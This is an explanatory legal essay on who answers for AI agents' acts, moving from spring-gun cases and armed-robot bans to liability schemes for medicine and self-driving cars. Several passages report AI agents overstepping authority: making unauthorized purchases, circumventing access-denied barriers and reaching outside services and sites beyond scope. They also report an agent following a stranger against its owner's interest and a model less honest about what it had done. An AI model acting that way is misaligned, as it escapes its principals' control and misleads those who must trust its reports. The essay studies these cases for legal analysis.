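The best-known American case is *Katko v. Briney* (Iowa Supreme Court, 1971). After several thefts from their unoccupied farmhouse, the Brineys rigged a shotgun to fire at the legs of anyone who opened a bedroom door. It badly wounded Marvin Katko, who had broken in to take old bottles and jars. He pleaded guilty to petty larceny and paid a $50 fine, then sued the Brineys and won $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages. Chief Justice Moore stressed that the case wasn't about a man's right to protect his home and family, since the Brineys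 lived several miles away. According to Legal Dictionary's *Katko v. Briney*, the court upheld the award because human life far outweighs an interest in personal property.

Don Ceballos, the defendant in *People v. Ceballos*, lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. In 1970 someone stole his tools, and two months later he found pry marks on the garage door, so he rigged a pistol to fire if the door opened. Two unarmed boys, aged 16 and 15, came back while he was out. The older boy forced the lock, and the pistol shot him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and he received probation.

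Ceballos argued that he could use a device to do whatever he could have done in person. Courts in several other states had accepted a version of this argument, but Burke (1974), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *People v. Ceballos*, rejected it. He wrote that deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion" and endanger children, firefighters and police officers, whereas a person who is present may realize there is no need to shoot. Even where courts accepted the argument, a reasonable mistake did not protect the device's owner, who escaped liability only if the intruder really was dangerous. Burke refused to apply that rule in criminal cases because guilt would depend on luck. Ceballos would have lost under it anyway, because nobody was home, so the burglary threatened no one's life.

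### A gun that can recognize a firefighter

A spring gun fires at whoever opens the door, but an AI system with a camera could recognize a firefighter's helmet, notice that an intruder is a child, give a warning and hold fire if the intruder runs. It might make fewer mistakes than a frightened homeowner in the dark. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, revisited *Katko* with security robots in mind, and the comparison has become more pressing as AI systems have improved.

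An accurate system would weaken Burke's point about discretion, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose 1,000 people come to houses unexpectedly at night and five are dangerous. A system that classifies 99% of people correctly would shoot about ten harmless visitors along with the five dangerous ones. Firefighters and confused neighbors are also likely to look unusual at night, when the system would be most likely to misjudge them.

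Burke's other reasons don't depend on accuracy. Nobody may kill a thief just to save tools in an empty garage, so a system that correctly determined that the house was empty could not shoot. Deadly force must also be necessary, and software can lock doors, sound an alarm, call the police and wake the owner. A robot confronting an intruder has no life of its own to protect, so it can take risks and wait for certainty when a person couldn't reasonably be expected to.

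The owner would also still have no defense of reasonable mistake. This is harsh if her system is more reliable than she is, but it gives her a strong reason not to install a deadly one. The rule based on luck is easier to criticize, because a system that checks for real danger before firing leaves much less to chance than a wire on a door.

The argument for allowing an AI-controlled gun is strongest when the owner is asleep at home and a man with a knife is on the stairs. In states that follow the older rule, she might avoid liability if he really was about to attack her. In California, she couldn't rely on that rule in a criminal case. If the system wakes her, shows her the video and fires only when she presses a button, she has made the decision herself and a court can apply ordinary self-defense law. If she watches the same video from her office while the house is empty, her life is not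 in danger.

Some states have banned spring guns. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) makes it a crime to set a spring gun or a trap that a person is meant to spring and that can seriously injure them. A defendant could argue that an intruder doesn't "spring" a gun if an AI agent controls when it fires. Courts read criminal statutes narrowly, so the argument could succeed unless the legislature updated the wording.

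### Bans on shooting from a distance

State legislatures began to restrict remotely operated guns because of internet hunting. John Lockwood, a Texan, ran the website Live-Shot.com, where customers paid $1,500 or more to kill an animal on a distant game farm. According to Live Science's *States Ban Hunting of Live Animals over the Internet*, the customer watched a feeding station on screen, moved the crosshairs over the animal and fired a rifle with a mouse click.

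In 2005, Texas banned Internet hunting, in which a person uses a computer to fire a rifle remotely at a live animal. The House Research Organization's *Prohibiting Internet hunting* (2005) lists the arguments legislators considered. Supporters of the ban, including the state rifle association, called the practice cruel and unsporting, and argued that nobody could verify whether the person at the computer had a Texas hunting license. Opponents replied that it let people with severe disabilities hunt, and that a human always supervised the rifle on site. The argument about licenses applies even more to AI agents, since the license holder might not be watching at all.

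About 42 states had similar bans as of 2024, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Map of State Internet-Hunting Laws*. Whether a ban covers AI-controlled weapons depends on its wording. The Texas Parks and Wildlife Code's *Computer-assisted Remote Hunting* (2005) forbids using software "to remotely control the aiming and discharge" of a firearm. Delaware's law, described in the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Hunting Issues*, covers software that lets someone who isn't at the hunt site control the weapon. A hunter who sat beside a rifle that an AI system aimed and fired would fall outside Delaware's ban and perhaps outside Texas's too. A rule the Texas wildlife commission adopted shortly before the statute would have prohibited this, because it required the hunter to be present and to operate the weapon personally.

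Congress banned armed private drones in 2018. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) warns that anyone who operates a drone with a dangerous weapon attached faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 per violation, unless the agency has specifically authorized the flight. A person who lets an AI agent fly the drone is still subject to this penalty, because under federal aviation regulations, operating an aircraft includes causing or authorizing its use.

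States have been slower to restrict armed robots on the ground. The most advanced bill is the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). It would criminalize knowingly making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing or operating a robotic device equipped with a weapon, with a minimum sentence of 18 months, and would let injured people sue. The bill covers devices that act on commands or "in response to sensor data", so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove whether a human or the software decided to fire. It exempts the military and some police uses, such as bomb disposal. It would also forbid using an unarmed robot to physically restrain someone, so a home security robot couldn't hold down a burglar.

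The bill has industry support. Boston Dynamics and other robot makers pledged in 2022 not to arm their products, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). The House passed the bill 155 to 1 on May 20, 2026, according to Ron Mariano's *House Passes Judiciary, Public Health and Transportation Bills* (2026). But LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) still listed it as being before a Senate committee at the end of August, a month after the formal session ended.

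California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in 2024 because he thought it restricted the police too much. A second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), failed in February 2026. Two other bills, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) and the Arkansas General Assembly's *House Bill 1504* (2025), would also ban armed robots and drones.

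AI providers can act faster than legislatures. In January 2025 a video spread in which a developer told ChatGPT that he was under attack from two directions and that it should "respond accordingly". A rifle beside him then turned and fired at the walls, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret*. OpenAI cut off his access and told Futurism that its policies forbid using its products to build or operate weapons, or to automate some kinds of systems that could endanger people. OpenAI could enforce these policies without proving that anyone had broken the law. But a provider can cut off only its own customers, so it can't stop someone who runs a downloaded model on his own computer this way.

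### The right to bear arms

The Second Amendment protects a right of "the people" to keep and bear arms, so software has no such right, but a gun owner could argue that her right includes arming a robot or letting software fire for her. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the amendment protects an individual's right to keep a handgun at home for self-defense, and that it extends in principle to bearable arms that didn't exist in the 18th century. The Court also described conditions on the commercial sale of guns as presumptively lawful, which supports the constitutionality of the rule that buyers must appear in person.

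The owner's argument is reasonable for software that only assists her, such as a lock that recognizes her fingerprint, but much weaker for a gun that fires without her. *Heller* defined bearing arms as carrying them, and nobody carries a mounted gun. The Court also limited the right to weapons in common use for lawful purposes, and few people own guns that software aims and fires.

Since *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the government must also show that a gun law is consistent with the country's historical tradition of regulation. New Jersey's 1771 ban on setting trap guns is a good precedent for regulating guns that fire on their own. Under *United States v. Rahimi* (2024), a modern law needs to match the principles behind the old ones, not their details. A gun owner could argue that legislators in 1771 were worried about a device that couldn't distinguish people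 from animals, but a judge could find a broader principle in the ban, that a person who wants to shoot must be present to decide.

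## Where nobody fully answers

An accountability gap occurs when an AI agent's act has legal effect under someone's right or license, but no one bears the full sanction or liability that would follow if a human had done it. Someone who sets a spring gun is responsible if it shoots someone, even if she was miles away. It is less clear who is responsible for some of the things AI agents do under a person's rights.

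Finding a gap therefore means comparing an AI agent's mistake with the same mistake made by a human. Suppose an AI agent renews a prescription that it should have refused. If the courts and the licensing board could impose less in total on the people behind the software than on a human assistant and his employer for the same mistake, the difference is the gap. The gap may be only partial, since a patient can recover every dollar he lost even though nobody faces professional discipline.

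In many disputes about AI agents, someone is responsible but it's hard to prove who. Suppose a company's agent pays a $5,000 invoice into a swindler's account. The company blames a recent update, the provider blames the company's instructions, and the provider has deleted the logs. One of them was careless and owes the money, but a court can't tell which. A hit-and-run driver who gets away creates the same problem. One way to tell whether a case is only hard to prove is to imagine that the court knew every fact. If nobody would bear the full consequences even then, there is a real gap in responsibility that better records wouldn't close. The trader whose AI agent learns to manipulate the market by itself is an example, since a complete record would only confirm that no human intended it.

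An agent's actions may leave nobody fully accountable when nobody had the intent that an offense requires, the usual sanctions don't work on software, one license covers far more work than one human could do, or several parties each control part of the agent.

### Offenses that need a guilty mind

Suppose a used-car dealer lets an AI agent answer customers' questions. A buyer asks whether a car has ever been in a crash, and the agent says no, although it has read a file that records a $6,000 repair after a collision. A salesman who gave that answer after reading the file would have committed fraud and could go to prison. The dealer must probably still compensate the buyer for the agent's answer, as Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot said. But criminal fraud requires a person who knew the statement was false, and here the agent isn't a person and the dealer never read the chat.

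Some professional offenses work the same way. The American Bar Association's model rule on candor forbids lawyers from *knowingly* making a false statement to a court. If a lawyer's AI agent invents a fact in a brief she never read, she has broken her duties of competence and supervision, but the penalty is often lighter than for lying to a judge.

An agent's records can make it seem odd to say that intent is missing. Cheong and colleagues describe an incident in which an agent recognized in its records that it should consult its owner before following a stranger's request about her files, then followed the request anyway. If a human assistant had written the same thing and then done the same, a prosecutor would have had much of the case against him.

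Existing doctrines help only if some human has a guilty mind. An adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft, and a court could apply the same rule to someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to cheat people. Deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as knowledge, so a dealer who had ignored three complaints about false answers might be guilty, while one who had received none would not be.

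The best reply is that nobody deserves prison for a lie that no human meant to tell, so the missing punishment isn't an injustice. This seems right about blame, but criminal law also exists to deter. If the dealer can be punished only for false answers she knows about, she has a reason not to read the chats, because she can still profit from the answers she doesn't see.

### Sanctions with no target

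Suspending a physician's license keeps her away from patients, and the fear of suspension makes other physicians careful. A board could keep software away from patients by making a clinic switch it off, but that threat can't make software careful, because software has no livelihood to lose. The penalty falls instead on the physician whose license the software used, who may never have seen the software's decision.

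*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this kind of misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, a human can absorb the blame, but this protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator" (quoted by EPIC, an organization of ethnographers). Memex's *This morning’s Observer column* gives three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

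An Uber self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 as she walked a bicycle across a road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept misclassifying her, and Uber had disabled the car's automatic emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. There was reason to blame Vasquez, who had been looking at a phone, but Uber had created a job that consisted mostly of watching a machine work, which people are bad at.

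Somebody does answer in a moral crumple zone, so it isn't itself an accountability gap. But lawmakers who want to spare the licensee can create a gap if they don't make someone else answer in her place. Utah did much of this when it promised not to discipline physicians who are only the named prescriber.

One could reply that sanctions only need to deter the people who build the software and decide where to use it. Engineers can also fix an error in every copy of a program within hours, whereas a suspended doctor's colleagues may learn nothing from the case. This reply is strong if a regulator can sanction the provider. But a medical board usually has much more power over the physician than over the company that trained the model, so the person it can most easily punish may be the one least able to fix the problem.

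### Ten thousand renewals on one license

A medical license doesn't limit how many decisions its holder may make, because until recently her working hours did. Suppose an AI system renews 10,000 prescriptions a month under one physician's license, and physicians review a random 10% of them. Suppose also that a reviewing physician would disagree with 9% of all the renewals. The 9% is an assumption borrowed from the early results of Utah's pilot with Doctronic. In the same results, neither of two physicians was ready to approve about 3%.

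| | All renewals | In the 10% sample | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| One physician would disagree | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| Neither of two physicians would approve | 300 | 30 | 270 |

A reviewer could dispute about 900 decisions, but no one reviews 810 of them. A disputed decision isn't necessarily harmful, since the reviewer may only want a recent blood test.

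With 1,000 reviews a month, the physicians could still estimate the disagreement rate to within about two percentage points, enough to notice if the system gets much worse. The sample is less useful for catching rare, dangerous errors. If five renewals a month are dangerous, there is a 59% chance that the sample contains none of them.

Scale also limits the sanction, because a medical board can revoke only one license, however many patients the errors affect. If 100 physicians each handled 100 of these renewals carelessly, the board could act against all 100 licenses.

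The best reply is that damages have no such limit, because each injured patient can sue. A court can also ask whether it was reasonable for a company to save money by reviewing only a tenth of its 10,000 renewals. Reading all of them at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, roughly what two full-time physicians work in a month. Whether the choice was reasonable depends partly on how many errors those physicians would catch.

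### Would a human reviewer notice?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the design of a trial that tested this in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six fictional cases. The researchers randomly assigned them to two groups. Both could consult suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70% of each group did. One group received error-free suggestions. The other received suggestions with serious errors, which the researchers had inserted in three of the six cases, according to the newsletter AI-Rx.

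Physicians who received flawed advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others. The reported effect was 14 percentage points, presumably after a statistical adjustment, since the raw scores differ by 11.6. If the whole raw difference came from the three cases with flawed advice, accuracy on those cases fell by about 23 points. The physicians who received flawed advice were also 18.3 points less accurate in their first-choice diagnoses.

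The trial doesn't show that AI makes doctors worse, because it had no group working without AI. It was also small and used an old model. Reviewers might do better with blood-pressure drug renewals, which are easier than diagnosing a stranger. But the physicians in the trial saw errors in half their cases, and a reviewer who sees an error in one of every hundred cases will probably pay less attention.

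Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that oversight is meaningful only if the reviewer has the information, authority and time to stop a mistake. The physicians in the trial were trained and free to reject any suggestion, but the wrong advice still misled many of them. So these conditions are necessary but don't guarantee that a reviewer will catch mistakes. The trial also casts doubt on the 9% in the renewal example. Utah's reviewers knew what the software had recommended, so they may have approved some renewals they would have questioned on their own.

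Researchers are looking for ways to make reviewers more skeptical. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial that tested a nudge on 72 physicians trained in AI. A nudge is a small change in how people receive information that leaves them free to choose.

A physician's review of an AI agent's decisions is better at establishing legal responsibility than at catching medical errors. A board can discipline her for a careless approval, whether or not she had a realistic chance of noticing the error. A state could therefore close the gap in responsibility by requiring her approval each time, but that could make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failures despite having little control over it.

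### Control in several hands

A user rarely controls everything an AI agent does. According to OpenAI, a business that uses its agents can restrict them to approved websites and applications, while OpenAI provides policies that require approval before consequential actions and an automated review of risky ones. The websites an agent visits also affect what it does through what they display and allow.

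Suppose a clinic tells its agent to keep enough flu vaccine in stock, and an administrator approves a reputable supplier's website. The agent's provider has set it to ask for confirmation before placing any order above $5,000. The supplier's website splits large orders into $1,000 orders, so the agent places ten in a row without asking, and most of the vaccine expires. A human assistant who placed all ten orders would have been careless, but here each party made a sensible choice and no one person made the whole decision.

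In most cases of split control, unlike this one, someone was at fault, but it is hard to find out who. Cheong and colleagues observe that a provider may have tested too little, knowingly exposed users to a danger, or accepted one risk to avoid a worse one. An outsider without logs or developer instructions can hardly tell these apart. A court with complete records could, so the main problem is proof. Artzt and deVadoss add that when several agents work in sequence, one may treat another's mistake as fact and act on it before a human checks it.

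The California Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The court let him sue all of them and left it to them to explain what had happened. A court could treat the companies behind an AI agent the same way, since they have the records and the user doesn't.

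Giving the user sole control would be simpler, but Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent ignoring its provider's safety rules to serve its user could help that person do serious harm.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Accountability gaps matter more because AI agents don't reliably do what people tell them. Newer agents are much better at following instructions, but they still sometimes do more than they should.

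OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of agents in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales systems. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, but each had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the model should stop and ask the user.

| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
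|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because OpenAI chose tasks likely to cause mistakes, but comparing them is more informative. Adding the policy to the older model helped nearly as much as switching to the newer one. The physician's risk of getting an unwanted $900 printer may therefore depend heavily on instructions her provider wrote.

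In another OpenAI test, the agent met a barrier such as an access-denied message. The older model tried to get around it in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%, mostly in low-stakes situations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also compares models from different companies on tasks chosen to provoke misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra caused unintended outcomes in 2.4% of them, compared with 9.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 11.5% for Claude Opus 5.

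When OpenAI simulated how its staff would use GPT-6 Astra for programming, serious misbehavior was rare and about half as common as with the older model. The new model still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval. OpenAI attributes such behavior partly to overeagerness and partly to reading instructions too permissively, as if anything were allowed unless clearly forbidden. Agency law's test for actual authority assumes the opposite, that an agent may not act for the principal unless the principal has authorized it.

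Progress hasn't been steady either. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026), Zeff reported that the model was more capable than its predecessor but less honest with users about what it had done. It was also more likely to continue with a task when it should have asked, sometimes using outside services that might not be safe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the bar on "staying within scope and authorisation", according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI did release a later model, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

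The two faults are worse together. If the agent honestly reports that it spent $900 on a printer, the user can return it the same day, but if the agent conceals the price, she may not find out until the card bill arrives.

Agents have also overstepped when they weren't being tested. According to IANS, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed US and Australian government websites in ways the company hadn't intended.

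### The argument that there is no gap

A skeptic can reply that somebody always chose to give the agent a card, a login or the use of a license. Anyone who makes such a choice carelessly can be liable for negligence. Artzt and deVadoss think the law has fallen behind, but their proposal would also tie legal duties to such a choice, namely the decision to let an agent act without prior human review.

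The evidence on overreach supports the skeptic. Negligence depends largely on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm, and a company that has published how often its model makes unauthorized purchases can hardly call one unforeseeable. Sometimes a company has more specific warnings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI failed to act on several signs of trouble before its agents breached another company's systems.

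Negligence law can also deal with scale. Many US judges use a test from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. In the renewal example, reading the other 9,000 renewals would take 300 hours a month. At $150 an hour, that costs $45,000, or $5 per renewal. If reading them would prevent one $100,000 injury in every 10,000 renewals, the expected saving is $10 per renewal, so it would be negligent not to read them. If it would prevent only one in every 50,000, the expected saving is $2 per renewal, so the company may leave them unread.

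In that second case, an injured patient may get nothing, even for an error that would be malpractice if a human made it. This is the main weakness of the skeptic's argument. A clinic that hires and supervises a nurse perfectly must still pay, as her employer, for her careless mistakes. Software can't be negligent in the legal sense, so a clinic that chose and monitored it perfectly might owe nothing for the same mistake. Cheong and colleagues explain that the employer's rule fits software badly because it asks whether an employee acted within the scope of the job, a test courts developed for people who get drunk or pursue private aims. Ayres and Balkin's proposal to hold programs to an objective standard of care would avoid most of this difficulty, but courts haven't generally adopted it.

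The skeptic's argument is strongest on split control. Whoever combines an agent, a set of permissions and a website can be expected to test how they work together, and a provider could have foreseen that some shops split large orders. The argument holds on scale only up to the point where more review stops being worthwhile, and it doesn't address the fact that a board can revoke a license only once.

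It also resolves part of the objection about sanctions. Disciplining a physician for her own careless choice to lend her license to a badly tested system is fairer than disciplining her for a renewal she never saw. But this doesn't help if her employer chose the system, or if the state has promised not to discipline her.

The argument fails when intent is missing. A jury could find the car dealer negligent for never checking what her AI agent told customers, and she would have to compensate the buyer. A jury couldn't convict her of fraud for that negligence, though a salesman who knowingly told the same lie could have gone to prison.

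## Laws and proposals that assign responsibility

A legislature can decide in advance who is responsible for what an AI agent does, rather than leave these cases to negligence law. Lawmakers and scholars have suggested the user, the provider, a new kind of licensed company, and the AI system itself.

The choice matters when, for example, a clinic uses an outside provider's AI agent to renew prescriptions in a physician's name. A man who takes a blood thinner tells the agent that his stools have turned black, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. A careful doctor would have told him to stop the drug and get help at once, but the agent renews it without the physician ever seeing his request. He ends up in the hospital, and his medical bills and lost wages total $100,000.

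### The user as employer

If the law treated the agent like a nurse on the clinic's staff, a court would ask only whether a careful human would have renewed the drug. If not, the clinic would pay, even if it had chosen and monitored the software well.

Some legal duties are already non-delegable, meaning that whoever owes them stays liable after giving the work to someone else. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed because a mechanic had repaired them badly. She had no reason to suspect a problem, but the California Supreme Court held her liable for the crash because a car owner can't delegate the duty to keep the brakes working.

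Recent statutes on AI don't go that far. Since January 1, 2026, the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, commonly known as AB 316, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), acknowledged that no defendant was known to have won with this argument.

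AB 316 doesn't impose liability without fault. The patient must still prove every part of his claim, and the clinic may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had worried that the bill would keep such evidence out of court. Senate amendments in September 2025 clarified which defenses remain, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). This is fair to defendants, but a clinic that can't argue that the agent acted on its own can still make much the same excuse by arguing that nobody could have foreseen this particular mistake.

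Utah has a similar rule for the laws that its Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it is no defense that generative AI made the unlawful statement or committed the unlawful act. A car dealer can't excuse a false answer by blaming her chatbot. But if the law she is accused of breaking requires knowledge, the state must still prove that she knew the answer was false. The rule covers only AI designed to simulate conversation with consumers, so an agent that places orders without conversing may fall outside it.

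The same chapter requires licensed professionals to follow all the rules of their occupation when they serve people through generative AI, and the state can fine them up to $2,500 per violation. But it has a safe harbor for anyone whose AI clearly discloses that it is AI, at the start of the interaction and throughout. Read literally, the safe harbor would block that fine even if the chatbot broke the occupation's other rules. A licensing board could still act under its own statute, unless the state had waived enforcement, as Utah did for physicians who are only named on Doctronic's renewals.

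An advantage of employer-style liability is that the patient knows to sue the clinic. The clinic chose the agent, saves money by using it, and can stop it from renewing blood thinners. But the clinic can't inspect or retrain the model, and a small practice might not survive a large judgment for an error it had no way to detect.

Doctors worry that they will be held personally liable. An American Medical Association (AMA) official quoted by Law360 objected to guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards because he thought it made physicians solely liable for harm from AI tools. In November 2026 the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use AI products as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). The AMA is looking after its members, but it has a good point about doctors whose hospitals require them to use a product. Under employer-style liability, the hospital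 would be the main target of those claims because it chose to require the product.

### The provider

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as well as to physical products. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and member states must write it into their national law.

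The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. If the technology's complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely, and the company must then disprove it. The company also remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply a needed safety update, which suits AI agents because they keep changing after people start to use them.

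Even under strict liability, the patient must show that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. If it misses fewer warning signs than doctors do, a court might decide that it isn't defective, even though it missed his. The directive also keeps a defense for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can restrict this defense. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost personal data but not purely financial losses, so a shopper whose agent overspent by $700 couldn't use it to recover the money.

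US courts have often treated software as a service, which makes product liability claims harder to bring. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also a 2025 Senate bill, would instead protect developers who publish enough about how their models work from many lawsuits over professionals' use of AI. The professional using the AI, such as a doctor or lawyer, would be responsible.

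Providers can also shift liability by contract. Bettelheim and Owens describe an Alabama wrongful-death case about software that screened people for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A provider whose agent renews prescriptions by itself couldn't easily use that argument, because no doctor makes the decision. But it could require the clinic to indemnify it, or reimburse it for patients' claims. The AMA's liability framework targets such clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

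The provider is usually best placed to prevent the next injury, because it can correct every copy of the agent at once. It can also spread the cost of injuries over all its customers. But it doesn't control everything, and it would be unfair to make it pay for the whole loss if the clinic had switched off the agent's questions about bleeding to save time.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the AMA's view that physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harms that physicians can't control. The AMA would therefore divide responsibility among developers, health systems and physicians according to each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. This approach is a sensible way to divide liability among companies, but it is less useful to the patient, who would have to sue all of them and wait while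 they argued about their shares.

### A licensed operator

Driving is where lawmakers have gone furthest in replacing a licensed human. Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car may drive itself only if a company becomes its "authorised self-driving entity". The company must have a good reputation, enough money and the necessary competence, and it answers to the regulator for how the car drives.

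Under the Act, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, she can't be guilty of offenses such as speeding or dangerous driving. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. She must also take over if the car gives her a proper warning, and she loses her protection if she ignores it. The Act therefore avoids blaming her for failing to supervise a machine she had good reason to trust.

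The regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend its authorization. Hiding safety information from the regulator is a crime, and responsible managers can also be prosecuted. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

US states differ on who is responsible for a self-driving car. Florida treats the automated driving system as the car's operator, although a program can't pay a fine. Texas avoids this problem by treating the system's owner as the operator. In California, police had no good way to ticket a driverless car until July 2026, when a new law let them send the company a notice of noncompliance.

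California can also restrict a company's permit. On November 11, 2026, it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

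This was a more precise sanction than the state used in 2023, when it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. A total ban on Waymo would also have been hard to justify on safety grounds. In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, so sending its passengers back to human drivers could well cause more injuries.

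The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed a similar change for drones. Under rules from 2016, a certified remote pilot is directly responsible for each flight of a small commercial drone. In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules for drones that fly beyond the operator's sight. Under these rules, the company flying the drones would hold the permit and appoint a supervisor for the whole operation, along with coordinators to watch the flights. Neither the supervisor nor the coordinators would need a pilot's certificate, which makes sense if the drones steer themselves and one employee watches dozens. The FAA reopened part of the proposal for comment in January 2026.

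The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would apply the same idea to medicine. The state would license a company to deliver clinical services through AI, including prescribing drugs that aren't controlled substances. If a patient reasonably relied on the service, the company would owe him the duties of a health-care provider and couldn't deny that he was its patient. The company would have to name a physician as medical director, but that role alone wouldn't make the physician liable for the AI's decisions.

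Supporters argue in the Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* that people already get medical advice from consumer apps, with no insurance behind it and no regulator watching. That is true, and a licensed company with a duty of care would be an improvement. The weakness lies in how hard it would be to control the company afterwards:

- Any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need a two-thirds vote of a board whose members the governor could remove at will. The bill reserves one of its 11 seats for a physician.
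- No other licensing board could restrict the use of these services.
- If the board missed its deadline, normally 90 days, the company would get a provisional license automatically after swearing that it met the requirements.

Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) points out that a medical board can examine a physician and ask her to explain her choice, but the only physician in this structure is legally protected. The UK's rules on managers who hide safety information would be a useful addition. The Idaho and Iowa bills based on earlier versions, including the Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766*, did not pass.

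### A license for the AI system

Others would license the system itself. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025) would treat a language model more like a nurse practitioner, because federal device rules suit software with one narrow task and a language model can do many. Penn LDI's *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* describes the steps. The system would take the equivalent of national board exams, then work under supervision at accredited health systems. Its license would list the tasks it may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. Each hospital would decide which of those tasks to allow, and the system would retake updated tests every year.

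This fits the technology better than a single approval before sale, because a model's performance can change and a hospital's patients may differ from those in the tests. The AMA also supports a kind of license that would permit a system to perform a defined clinical function, but not to practice medicine. Someone would still have to choose the passing score. Tanner (2026) reported in *States split on regulating AI in medicine* that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows.

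A license for software also doesn't determine who is liable. Bressman and colleagues would make the supervising clinician and the institution liable for higher-risk tasks, and the developer liable as the system gains autonomy, for example on lower-risk tasks. In an editorial published with the proposal, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call liability "a thorny question" and doubt whether medical boards' methods will transfer easily. The proposal also puts the most liability on human supervisors for the tasks where an overlooked error does the most damage.

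When a medical board suspends a careless doctor, her colleagues can see her patients. But every copy of an AI system has the same flaw, so revoking its license would stop them all at once. If the system renewed a million prescriptions a month, about 200 full-time physicians would have to take over the work, assuming each renewal took them two minutes. The Cicero Institute's bill would require a company that lost its license to transfer its patients' records within 72 hours, but there would still need to be enough doctors to use them.

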